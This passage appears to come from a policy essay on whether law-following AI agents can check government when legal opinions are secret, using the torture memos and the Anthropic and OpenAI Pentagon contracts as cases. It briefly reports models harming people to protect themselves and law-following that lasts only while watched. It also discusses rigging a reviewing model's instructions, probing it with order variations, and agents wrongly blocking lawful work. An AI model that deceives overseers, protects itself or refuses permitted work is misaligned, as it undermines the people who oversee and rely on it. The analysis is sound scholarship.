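If the agent had looked for contrary authority, it would have found no court rulings on the torture statute, because the Justice Department had never prosecuted anyone under it. But it should have noticed that the opinion covered only torture, when the United States had also undertaken, with reservations, to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. David Margolis, the official who later cleared Yoo and Jay Bybee of misconduct, still faulted them for "overstating the certainty of their conclusions and underexposing countervailing arguments", according to DOJ Office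 of Professional Responsibility (2010). The agent could also have read the State Department's human rights report, published that month, which criticised Saudi Arabia for depriving prisoners of sleep, one of the ten techniques OLC had approved. A diplomatic report isn't law, but this one was a reason to doubt that the question was as easy as OLC had made it look.

The opinion was in force in March 2003, but its status was less clear by May 27, 2004, when Goldsmith (2004) strongly recommended that the CIA keep waterboarding suspended while OLC checked the facts. He did not withdraw the opinion, so an agent that had the opinion but not his letter would have concluded that the approval stood.

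It was also unclear which prisoners the opinion covered. OLC had written about Abu Zubaydah. It later agreed that the same principles could cover other prisoners, on the same factual assumptions, so the agent would have needed evidence that OLC had already agreed to this. The opinion's list of techniques would have been easier to apply. A few months earlier, a CIA officer had frightened another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, with an unloaded handgun and a power drill. Neither was on the list, so an agent that had read it would have known that OLC had not approved them.

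The opinion and the practice differed most on the facts. The CIA had told OLC what waterboarding would involve, and the CIA Inspector General later compared that description with videotapes, logs and cables.

| | What OLC assumed | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Not substantial | At least 83 applications to Abu Zubaydah in August 2002, and 183 to Mohammed in March 2003 |
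| Water | A small amount, applied to a cloth in a controlled way | Large volumes, poured continuously |
| Length of each application | 20 to 40 seconds of restricted air | Mostly under 10 seconds for Abu Zubaydah |

The interrogators have some defence on the last row, because the inspector general counted each pouring of water as a separate application. Even so, 83 applications in a month are hard to reconcile with a promise that repetition would not be substantial. One of the psychologists who carried out the interrogations acknowledged that the CIA's method differed from the training because it was "for real".

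An agent with the records from August 2002 would therefore have had grounds to stop before planning another session, without deciding whether OLC had read the statute correctly. This is also the checklist's main weakness, because three of its four questions test only whether an order fits the opinion, and an order can fit a bad opinion. If the interrogators had kept exactly to the description, and OLC had already extended its advice to Mohammed, only the question about contrary authority would have given the agent grounds to stop.

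### What an agent could do that officials could not

The interrogation records also provide the best argument for access. The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah in August 2002. The inspector general's office watched the tapes in May 2003 and finished its report a year later. Goldsmith then wrote that some of the information appeared to have come from that inquiry, and that practice might not have matched what OLC had assumed. By then 21 months had passed, and the CIA had waterboarded two more men. In 2005 Steven Bradbury noted the difference in a footnote to one of his memoranda, according to HuffPost's *IG Report*.

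An AI agent with both the opinion and the daily cables could have compared them after every session. It could also check every classified opinion in force against the statutes, later court rulings and the record of what officials were doing. Few people were able to compare the opinion with the practice. OLC had the opinion but had to rely on the CIA for the facts. The medical staff at the detention sites could see the practice, but the CIA had left their office out of the original analysis.

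Having both the opinion and a record of events was not always enough. In late 2002 a CIA lawyer watched the tapes to check them against OLC's advice and reported no deviation. Six months later the inspector general's staff watched the same tapes and found that the technique differed from the one in the advice. They also found that some tapes were blank or broken, and that 21 hours, including two waterboarding sessions, were missing. An AI that had read the opinion still could not have compared it with events the tapes didn't show.

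Discovering a gap doesn't necessarily close it, either. In July 2003 the CIA told Attorney General John Ashcroft that it had waterboarded one man 119 times. According to Goldsmith's memo, Ashcroft advised appropriate caution about numbers but thought the repetitions were consistent with the principles behind OLC's advice. Goldsmith took care to limit this approval to how often the CIA had used the technique, so it didn't cover the volume of water. An agent that reported the discrepancy might have obtained only a similar oral approval, but the report would at least have forced someone senior to decide in 2002, before the worst of the repetition.

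### Would a model argue back?

Reading an opinion helps only if the agent can tell good opinions from bad ones. In the worked example, the careful office approved 570 lawful orders and 80 unlawful ones. Suppose an agent reads the opinions, finds the flaw in half of the bad ones, and wrongly faults one good opinion in twenty. It would carry out 40 unlawful orders instead of 80 and refuse about 28 more lawful ones, so the total loss would fall from 350 to about 219. An agent that found every opinion persuasive would stay at 350, the same as one that only confirmed that the opinion existed.

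Where the published law looks clear, a persuasive memo could do real damage. If an order starts with a 90 percent chance of being unlawful, it still has a 50 percent chance after this fairly good reader finds no fault in the opinion, so the agent should refuse. An agent that let the argument convince it would do worse than one that had never read the opinion.

Several experiments bear on this indirectly. Okamoto and colleagues found that a manager's worthless authorisation swayed some models badly, while the newer models that Zhang tested mostly resisted a false one. Both studies used short claims, which put a different kind of pressure on a model than a long memorandum full of citations. GPT-4o followed precedent faithfully in Posner and Saran's simulated appeal, which could be a liability here because an OLC opinion resembles a precedent but doesn't bind courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme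 gave their models both sides' arguments and still got unstable answers, and a secret opinion generally supplies only one side. None of these four studies showed a model a full one-sided legal argument and measured how far its answer shifted.

The famous disclosed memos would be poor material for such a test, since a model trained on public text has probably read the criticism of them too. It would be better to have lawyers write new opinions, remove the main contrary authority from half of them, and check whether the incomplete opinions raise the model's confidence less. Without waiting for the results, developers could have the agent write down its reading of the public law before it opens the opinion, as a simple precaution. Afterwards, the agent could write the best case against the opinion. A supervisor could then see how much the opinion changed the agent's view and which argument changed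 it.

People may also defer to the agent. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the department needs to train its staff against automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to machines. If an agent has read a secret opinion and found it sound, an officer who would otherwise have doubted the opinion may accept it.

### Between full access and none

The government could give the agent an unclassified summary. This avoids most of the security problems, and British courts accepted something similar when GCHQ published a short description of its safeguards. But the three pages of bullet points were in effect a summary, and they show how one can go wrong. The passage that the CIA Inspector General quotes lists waterboarding as a permitted technique but omits OLC's assumptions about how often interrogators would do it and how much water they would use. The drafters also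 extended the permission to "comparable" approved techniques. A summary that an agent could rely on would have to state the assumed facts, the scope and the date, and someone outside the agency that wants to act should write it.

Independent lawyers with security clearances could provide the missing opposing argument, as they sometimes do at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). One of them could write a reply to each important classified OLC opinion, and the agent would read the two together. This would improve quality more than anything else proposed here, and it would help human readers equally. But it would be slow, and the executive branch would have to pay for arguments against its own plans and clear the people making them.

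A separate reviewing model could handle the volume. It would run inside the compartment with the opinion, the independent lawyer's reply and the operational records. The working agent would send it an order and get back "covered", "not covered" or "refer to a lawyer". For the two hundred files, the reviewer might find that the memorandum exists but concerns foreigners, or that it expired last year, and the working agent would receive only "not covered". Even these short answers reveal something, so the reviewer should log the questions and limit how many variations of an order one officer can try.

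The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so the reviewer need not be a copy of the agent it checks, although models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Who controls the reviewer matters more, because if the people running an operation can also write the reviewer's instructions, they can make it answer "covered". Outsiders would struggle to find out who those people are. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November the Pentagon's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two top leaders on its website, and spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of Maven.

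## When a contract allows "all lawful uses", whose reading of the law counts?

An AI company can restrict how a government uses its models by training them to refuse certain requests or by writing limits into the contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contractual limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything lawful, while Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses even if they were lawful. If a contract permits every lawful use, somebody has to decide which uses are lawful, and in national security work government lawyers often decide that in secret. Classified legal opinions therefore affect what the Pentagon's terms would permit, although the dispute wasn't about those opinions.

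### What the two sides wanted

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over this wording. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it.

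Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI systems weren't yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he objected to the law itself. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, and that this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology. A promise to use Claude lawfully therefore wouldn't have satisfied him even if every legal interpretation had been public.

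The Pentagon gave its reasons mainly in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and he accused the company of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had publicly denied any intention of conducting mass surveillance. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

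On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She set aside the designation under the narrower statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the broader statute by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under that law without having a bad motive.

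Both cases are still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal of Lin's earlier preliminary order as pending in October. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems.

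### The law at signing, or the law as it changes

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27 and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The published terms allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", operational requirements, and established safety protocols. Other clauses cite specific laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

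The government could change those laws after signing. OpenAI says that the contract refers to them "as they exist today", so its models would have to stay within the old limits even if the government relaxed them. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous authors who consulted a national security lawyer, quotes OpenAI's head of national security partnerships as saying that the company intended the phrase to mean the law as it stood when the parties signed. The post calls this a highly non-standard interpretation and points out that the main clause doesn't mention current law.

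The published wording mostly supports the critics. It dates only one document, the Pentagon's January 25, 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Some surveillance statutes have years in their names, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but nobody thinks the parties meant the 1978 text. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that negotiators who dated one document would have dated the others if they had wanted to fix which versions applied. OpenAI's stated intention might help it in a dispute over ambiguous words, but it would help more if the Pentagon had publicly stated the same intention.

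The dispute isn't hypothetical, because Section 702 lapsed a few months after OpenAI signed.

### The public text, or the classified interpretation

Fixing the applicable law as of the signing date wouldn't exclude secret interpretations. If OLC had a classified opinion in force on February 27, the executive branch would treat it as settling what the law meant that day. OpenAI might think it had agreed to the published statute, while the Pentagon thought it had agreed to the statute as OLC interpreted it.

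Some of the authorities in the contract are also easier to change than others. Only Congress can amend the surveillance act, but the contract also relies on Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence gathering, and on the Pentagon's own directives. The Pentagon can rewrite its directives, and according to OLC, a president can silently depart from an executive order. Either change could let the Pentagon do more with the models under the same contract.

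The published extracts don't make clear whose interpretation prevails. The Pentagon's officials would presumably follow OLC, as they do on other questions. They regard the boat strikes as lawful and cite a memo they won't publish, so they would presumably think a contract for all lawful uses covers helping to choose which boats to attack. OpenAI could reply that "lawful" means what a court would find lawful, and courts don't have to follow OLC. Astral Codex Ten says reporters and employees should ask OpenAI who determines that a use is unlawful and what the company can do if it disagrees.

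OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. To do that, it would have to find out how the government was using its models and have some basis for calling that use unlawful. OpenAI is better placed to find out than Anthropic was. It runs its models in the cloud, where it operates its own filters, and says that its employees with security clearances will be "in the loop". Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits.

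However, finding out about a use doesn't reveal the legal theory behind it. An OpenAI engineer with a clearance might still not be allowed to see the opinion. If the company went to court, the state secrets privilege could end the case before a judge decided what "lawful" meant. The people whose data the Pentagon was using would probably lack standing to sue. Terminating the contract would end OpenAI's part in the work, but the Pentagon could rely on the same opinion with another supplier.

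### An example with purchased location data

A Pentagon analyst might buy a year of phone-location records covering a large American city. She might then ask a model to find every phone that visited a certain foreign consulate and work out where its owner lives. Most visitors would be people who needed visas.

Under public law, much depends on where the records came from. Amodei writes that the government can buy records of people's movements without a warrant. The Astral Codex Ten post largely agrees, but makes an exception for certain cell phone location data because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision. That case involved records investigators had demanded from phone companies, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it applies to purchased records. The laws and directives cited in OpenAI's contract also require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

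A careful AI would therefore ask who sold the records and why the analyst wanted the list. If the records came from advertising companies and she was tracing a suspected spy's contacts, the AI would have fair grounds to think the search was lawful. Under a clause that allowed all lawful uses, it should then run the search. This is roughly the use that worried Amodei, and a lawfulness standard permits it even without a secret legal opinion.

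Now suppose there is also a classified opinion that neither the company nor the model has seen. Under this opinion, the 2018 decision never applies to purchased data, and a foreign intelligence purpose exists whenever a dataset might include someone in touch with a foreign agent. The second conclusion resembles the argument the government once used to treat nearly all Americans' telephone records as "relevant" to an investigation. The analyst can now ask for the movements and home address of everyone in the city, and the Pentagon will consider the request lawful.

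The model would probably judge the larger request unlawful from public sources, because nobody reading the published rules would expect "defined purpose" to cover a whole city. It would then be told that the lawyers had approved the request. If OpenAI noticed the request and protested, the Pentagon could also cite the lawyers' approval and say that their reasons were classified. OpenAI might be right that the Pentagon had broken the contract, but it couldn't respond to the lawyers' reasoning without seeing it.

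The secret opinion could also be stricter than public law. If government lawyers had privately concluded that even the consulate search needed a warrant, the model would be helping with a use the contract prohibited, and OpenAI would have no reason to object.

### What OpenAI added in March

On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that changes the result. It prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which the Pentagon "understands" to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. The Astral Codex Ten post complained that nothing in the contract stopped the Pentagon from using ChatGPT to analyse purchased data, but it doesn't take account of this addition.

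The new wording seems to rule out the search of the whole city and probably the consulate search too, but a Pentagon lawyer would have two ways around it. The prohibition begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which he could read as forbidding only what those laws already forbid. It also covers only deliberate surveillance, so he could argue that the analyst was looking for foreign agents and that the Americans' records were incidental. Astral Codex Ten explains that the government already makes a similar distinction with intercepted communications. It may not seek Americans' messages in bulk, but it may keep those it obtains while looking for something else.

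OpenAI is more convincing on the first argument. Much of the government's buying of personal data is legal, so mentioning purchased data would have served little purpose if the clause prohibited only illegal surveillance. The argument about incidental records is harder to dismiss, because the word "deliberate" can be read as leaving them outside the prohibition.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

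A contract can't stop a use that the company never hears about, but the model may still refuse to help. In September 2026, documents from a lawsuit suggested that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal with the military. The updated deal would have required OpenAI to deliver and test "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

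OpenAI said it had never agreed to this. Its spokesperson said that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson also said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

The government's account changed several times before that. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said that version was not final and promised to send the correct one but gave no date. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. The February 27 agreement on classified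 networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon proposed the phrase. The documents don't prove that OpenAI accepted it, and confusion between drafts would explain most of what happened. Outsiders can't rule out that the redactions hide other wording with a similar effect.

Government agencies can have innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. A military model that refused to discuss weapons would be of little use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

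A refusal rate counts good and bad refusals together. If one request in a thousand is unlawful, a model that refuses exactly those requests has a refusal rate of 0.1 percent and looks worse than a model that refuses nothing. Measuring only refusals of *lawful* requests would fix this in principle, but the Pentagon would do the measuring. If a secret opinion had approved the search of the whole city, a refusal would count as a mistake, and engineers would try to train the model to stop refusing such requests.

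OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs around its models, and that it doesn't supply models with the guardrails off. Astral Codex Ten concludes that OpenAI's limits could work only if these safeguards are allowed to block some lawful uses. That would be hard to reconcile with a contract for "all lawful purposes". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in OpenAI's earlier deal for the Pentagon's unclassified platform, the phrase meant that the company could not impose its own restrictions for moral or technical reasons.

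### Prohibiting a use by name

Anthropic's two exclusions describe conduct and don't depend on the word "lawful". If OLC issued an opinion that mass surveillance of Americans was legal, the contract would still prohibit it. A model applying the exclusion wouldn't need to know whether the opinion existed. In the location example, it would have to determine whether the records covered large numbers of Americans, which it could often do from the data.

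Somebody still has to interpret the named prohibition. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought the company's limits needed work. "Mass surveillance" isn't a term in American surveillance law. Cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists are legal but could count as mass surveillance. He asked whether the exclusion also covered analysing data that somebody else had collected, such as disease records or a map of where Americans live in an area the military might bomb. He noted that defining the term as *unlawful* surveillance wouldn't help, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses.

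Wittes suggested limiting the exclusion to covertly acquiring bulk data on Americans for intelligence purposes without a warrant or similar legal process. This definition is clearer, and it would apply even to legal programmes. But he deliberately left out analysis, so a model could map the consulate's visitors once somebody else had bought the records, which is very close to the use Amodei had described.

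| Contract term | Search for consulate visitors, under public law | Search of the whole city, after a secret opinion |
|---|---|---|
| All lawful uses, with no other limit | Probably allowed | Allowed, as the Pentagon reads it |
| OpenAI's March wording | Probably prohibited | Prohibited, unless the Pentagon calls the records incidental |
| Anthropic's exclusion | Depends on what counts as "mass" | Prohibited |
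| Wittes's definition | Analysis allowed | Analysis allowed |

The government could also adopt a private definition of a contract term such as "mass surveillance". Astral Codex Ten reports that agencies use "collecting" to mean only searching a database, not adding data to it. This is how a director of national intelligence could deny under oath that the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans.

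The best protection is to write the prohibition in terms of facts that both sides can check. For example, a contract could forbid using a model to analyse the movements of more than 1,000 Americans without court approval. Government lawyers would have much less room to reinterpret this rule in secret. An analyst could still split the analysis of a city into thousands of smaller requests, so the rule would have to count related requests together. The rule would also block some harmless work, such as using real traffic data to plan evacuation routes.

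A list of prohibitions also covers only what its drafters thought of. Anthropic's exclusions wouldn't clearly have applied to the boat strikes, in which human commanders order the attacks, or to an interrogation like those of 2002. For anything not on the list, the company must rely on the law, so a developer with such a list would still want its model to recognise an unlawful order.

### Should a company set limits on an elected government?

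Trump objected that the commander in chief and the people he appoints decide how the military fights, not a company through its terms of service. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the D.C. Circuit majority similarly wrote that balancing the competing risks was a job for the president and the secretary. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

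Some critics of military AI share the concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. A company might also exclude a use for a bad reason, such as pleasing a foreign customer, and if every major supplier excluded the same use, the effect would be close to that of a law.

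Anthropic replied that it wasn't claiming such power. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers, and he offered to help it move to one. Wittes thinks a company may decide what uses it will sell its product for, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy something else. This is a good answer as long as alternatives exist, and by May the Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified networks.

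Secrecy weakens the democratic objection, which assumes that the public has already set the limits through its elected representatives, so a company that adds more is overruling them. If the limit officials apply comes from a classified opinion, the public has never seen it, and most of Congress may not have either. People can read and criticise a published contract term, and Congress can pass a law to override it. But these contracts are only partly public. OpenAI has released extracts, and the Pentagon blacked out much of what it disclosed. The lawyers who write secret opinions also at least answer to an elected president.

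The objection is therefore strongest against a company that wants to approve individual operations, as Michael says Anthropic did when it talked about exceptions by phone. It is weaker against a limit that both sides agreed to in advance and published.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make even agreed limits hard to keep. The majority read the statute to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. A developer that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders could arguably fit that description if the Pentagon thought the refused orders were lawful. The court was not considering such a model, and a later court might treat one differently. But Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security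 threat". A supplier might face that choice over an order that rests on a legal opinion it isn't allowed to read.

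## Does secrecy defeat law-following as a check on government?

Suppose the Pentagon buys a model that refuses unlawful orders and never presses the supplier to change it. Officials could still get round the refusals by changing what counts as lawful, in a document the model can't read. The argument that this defeats the whole idea runs as follows:

1. A law-following AI restrains an order only through its view of what the law requires.
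2. The government can issue a secret interpretation that permits any order it wants to give.
3. The AI must accept that interpretation, or at least has no means of rebutting it.
4. So the AI stops an order only when the government is willing to be stopped.

If this is right, the proposal fails against a leader who is trying to seize or abuse power, which is the case O'Keefe and colleagues most want it to handle. It might still catch careless officials.

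### Does the AI restrain orders only through its view of the law?

This is nearly true by definition, but an agent also needs facts to apply the law, and an opinion can't change what happened. An agent that stopped the waterboarding because interrogators were pouring more water than OLC had assumed would be enforcing the secret opinion, not disputing it. To keep an agent from stopping on such grounds, the lawyers would have to write an opinion broad enough to cover any facts. One senator's description of the boat memo suggests that lawyers sometimes do. A developer can also add limits that don't depend on the law, as Anthropic did with its two exclusions.

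*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that a law-following AI may not reliably restrain anyone. It cites experiments by Anthropic in which models caused harm to protect themselves or their goals, even though nobody had given them a politically contested aim. It warns that law-following could be "merely performative" and last only while the agent thinks somebody is watching. This concern is greater for classified programmes, which few people can watch. But it applies to any trained behaviour, and it would remain even if the government published all its legal opinions.

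### Can the government always get an opinion?

Most officials can't obtain a secret legal opinion on their own. The state prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine has no right to request one from OLC. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that lower-level officials like him hold enormous power over ordinary people, and most of them can't use secret law to get around an agent that refuses. The officer who wants the two hundred files is better placed because his agency could ask for an opinion, but he can't write one himself.

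The claim is much closer to the truth for a president. In 2004, OLC and the acting attorney general refused to support part of the surveillance programme. President Bush renewed the programme anyway, and changed course only when senior officials prepared to resign.

A president can also change who gives the advice. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force (Defense One, 2025). He told reporters that this cleared "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". In August, Colonel Paul Meagher, the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, raised legal concerns about the planned boat strikes, and officials pushed him aside, according to an NBC News report relayed by Common Dreams. OLC issued its memo on September 5.

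A determined administration can therefore probably get the opinion it wants. It needs some weeks and some willing lawyers, and it risks people knowing afterward that others objected. Those difficulties might deter an agency from seeking legal justification for something minor, but they are unlikely to deter a president.

### Must the agent accept the opinion?

An agent that can't rebut a memo it hasn't seen can still decline to act on it. A bank clerk doesn't transfer money just because she can't disprove a caller's claim to own the account. The argument that the agent "must accept" the memo works only if the agent treats an unanswered claim as good enough to act on.

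For human lawyers in the executive branch, those words may already be close to true. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that military lawyers have lost the heads of their legal chain, and that an executive order requires them to follow OLC's opinion. As a result, they assure commanders that the boat strikes are lawful. An executive order can't make a model accept OLC's opinion, but its developer can through training, and the agency can through the instructions it gives the model.

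Whether the agent defers to a claimed legal opinion is therefore a design decision, so the answer depends on who makes it. If the executive branch can choose an agent that accepts every claimed opinion, secrecy does defeat the check. However, a government with that much control could equally choose an AI henchman that obeys without an opinion. Secrecy mainly makes the choice look respectable, because an agency can describe a deferential agent as one that respects authorised legal advice, and the public can't see what the advice permits.

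### Which orders could an agent still stop?

An agent that doesn't defer automatically has to rely on its reading of the published law and on the facts it can see. How well it can judge from these whether an order is lawful depends on the order.

The case for law-following as a check is strongest for manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to kill shipwrecked survivors, which no secret opinion about the war could make lawful. But the check depends on how the order is described to the AI agent. An agent told to hit the survivors can recognise that the order is unlawful. If an officer instead asks it to finish sinking a wreck and gives it only coordinates, it may not know that anyone is in the water.

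An agent's design matters most when an order contradicts the ordinary meaning of a public statute. Officials have the most use for a secret interpretation in these cases, because they don't need one to do what a statute plainly allows. A deferential agent would have helped with waterboarding and with the bulk collection of telephone records. An agent that kept to the published text would probably have refused to help with waterboarding. It would have faced a harder choice about the telephone records if someone had shown it the court's orders, because judges have an authority over the meaning of statutes that OLC lacks.

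Law-following is a much weaker check on government when legality depends on secret facts, such as whether a boat belongs to a cartel or whether a judge has authorised the two hundred files. The agent can ask for the fact instead of the legal opinion, and an official could confirm that a court order exists without revealing any legal theory. But the people who supply the facts usually want the operation to go ahead. According to a Just Security article on lawyers' professional responsibility, there is reason to ask whether officials told military lawyers to take certain facts about the boat strikes as given. Someone could put the same assumptions into an agent's instructions, and the agent might have no way to test them, though it could record that it had been told what to assume.

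Where the law is unsettled, as with a president's power to use force without congressional approval, an agent can stop very little because there is no clear public rule for the secret opinion to violate. Arguably, it shouldn't try. He et al. point out that legal institutions have ways to control ambiguity, such as appeal courts that review how judges interpret texts, but developers have nothing comparable for their models. An agent that refused in such a case would be imposing its developer's preferred interpretation on the government.

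This gives officials an incentive to make settled questions look unsettled. If an agent counts any disagreement among lawyers as doubt, a single OLC opinion contradicting a plain statute would create enough doubt for the agent to carry out the order. A developer could guard against that by having the agent give little weight to the opinions of lawyers who work for whoever wants to act.

### Human officials were also in the dark

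Many officials have been in the same position as an AI agent that can't read the governing opinion. The NSA's lawyers vouched for a programme whose legal justification they had never seen, and the commanders in the boat campaign may have heard only the memo's conclusions. Most of these people went along. It is fairer to compare an AI agent with them than with an ideal official who reads everything and resigns on principle.

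Still, a human official can refuse to waterboard a prisoner because it is cruel, whatever the statute means. An agent designed only to follow the law might have no such reason to refuse, though most commercial models also have some ethical training. Officials can also threaten to resign, which worked in 2004 because the president would have had to explain why the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI had left. When an agent refuses, nobody gives up a career, and an operator can start another copy with different instructions.

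People can also take a problem to someone else. According to The Cipher Brief, a military lawyer who judges an order clearly unlawful must advise the commander to disobey it. If the commander ignores the advice, the lawyer should raise the matter with lawyers at higher commands. Other officials can approach an inspector general or a cleared member of Congress. An AI agent on a classified network has only the channels its operators give it.

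Recent events show how easily a government can weaken these human safeguards. Meagher reportedly raised his concerns before the first strike, but the campaign went ahead. According to the same Just Security article, a single *Washington Post* story reported that an official had described the lawyers as unanimous and that government lawyers who raised concerns later lost their posts. Agreement among the lawyers means little if those who disagreed had to leave, and agreement among AI models would mean just as little if the Pentagon kept only those that rarely refused.

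In some respects an AI agent would do better than a person. It has no pension or promotion to protect and no need for a legal opinion that shields it from prosecution. It can check the statute every time it gets an order, while a busy analyst may never do so.

The main difference between human staff and AI agents is how many people must cooperate. A government that replaces what O'Keefe and colleagues call a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce with copies of one model needs only the cooperation of whoever controls that model. But outsiders can test in advance whether a model would go along with an illegal order, which they can't do with a thousand clerks. Having an agent work alongside those clerks adds a safeguard, while using it to replace them trades a safeguard that has sometimes worked for an untried one.

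### How refusals would change legal advice

If agents refused doubtful orders until someone produced a written opinion, OLC would have to write more formal opinions instead of advising orally or by email. An agent that insisted on a finished document would have delayed the first boat strike by at least three days, because the memo didn't yet exist. The delay would have been modest, and the agent and others would then have had a text to examine.

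Unlike a phone call, a written opinion can also be published later. After the 2011 military operation in Libya, OLC released its opinion within two weeks, and it eventually released the one on the 2018 strikes in Syria. Another Just Security article argues that publication made the executive branch "show their homework", even though people kept disputing the reasoning.

But a government could also mass-produce opinions until its AI agent accepted one. AI can draft a legal memorandum in minutes, so if the agent rejected an office's first draft, the office could try another. If each draft had an independent 10 percent chance of being accepted, 20 drafts would give the office an 88 percent chance of success. The lawyers wouldn't have to believe any of them. A human would still have to sign, but that slows the process only if the signer reads the draft. A better protection is to make the office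 register an opinion before anyone shows it to an agent, so that the office can't keep revising the text until the agent accepts it.

Choosing a model that defers would take less effort than writing good opinions or mass-producing bad ones. The Pentagon's proposal for models with "minimal refusal rates" could favor such models, although nothing suggests that secret opinions were the reason for it. An agency that wanted a model that defers to its secret opinions could ask for one in the same words.

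### When an agent blocks a lawful operation

The opposite worry is that an agent that knows too little might block a lawful government action. If an AI agent had helped plan the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, it would have seen an order to fly armed troops into Pakistan without telling the Pakistani government. It could have made a respectable case from public sources that the order was illegal. The lawyers on the operation weren't allowed to consult even the attorney general. If the agent had refused to help until someone outside the operation confirmed the approval, the planners would have had to share the secret more widely or do without the agent.

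O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. An agent that relied on its own legal judgment might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and could threaten the stability of the legal order if it readily acted on them. It could do more damage than a single eccentric official, because thousands of copies of one model could all refuse on the same day for the same bad reason.

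The harm from a refusal depends on whether people can still do the work without AI. In 2011 they could, so a refusal would have caused extra work and some delay. Once an agency no longer has staff who can plan a raid or search a database without AI, a refusal becomes a veto. This makes refusal more effective against unlawful orders, but also more dangerous when the agent misjudges a lawful one. That risk is a good reason to reserve outright refusal for clear cases. For doubtful orders, the agency could let a named senior official overrule the agent and send a record of the decision to the inspector general.

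### Reforming secret law

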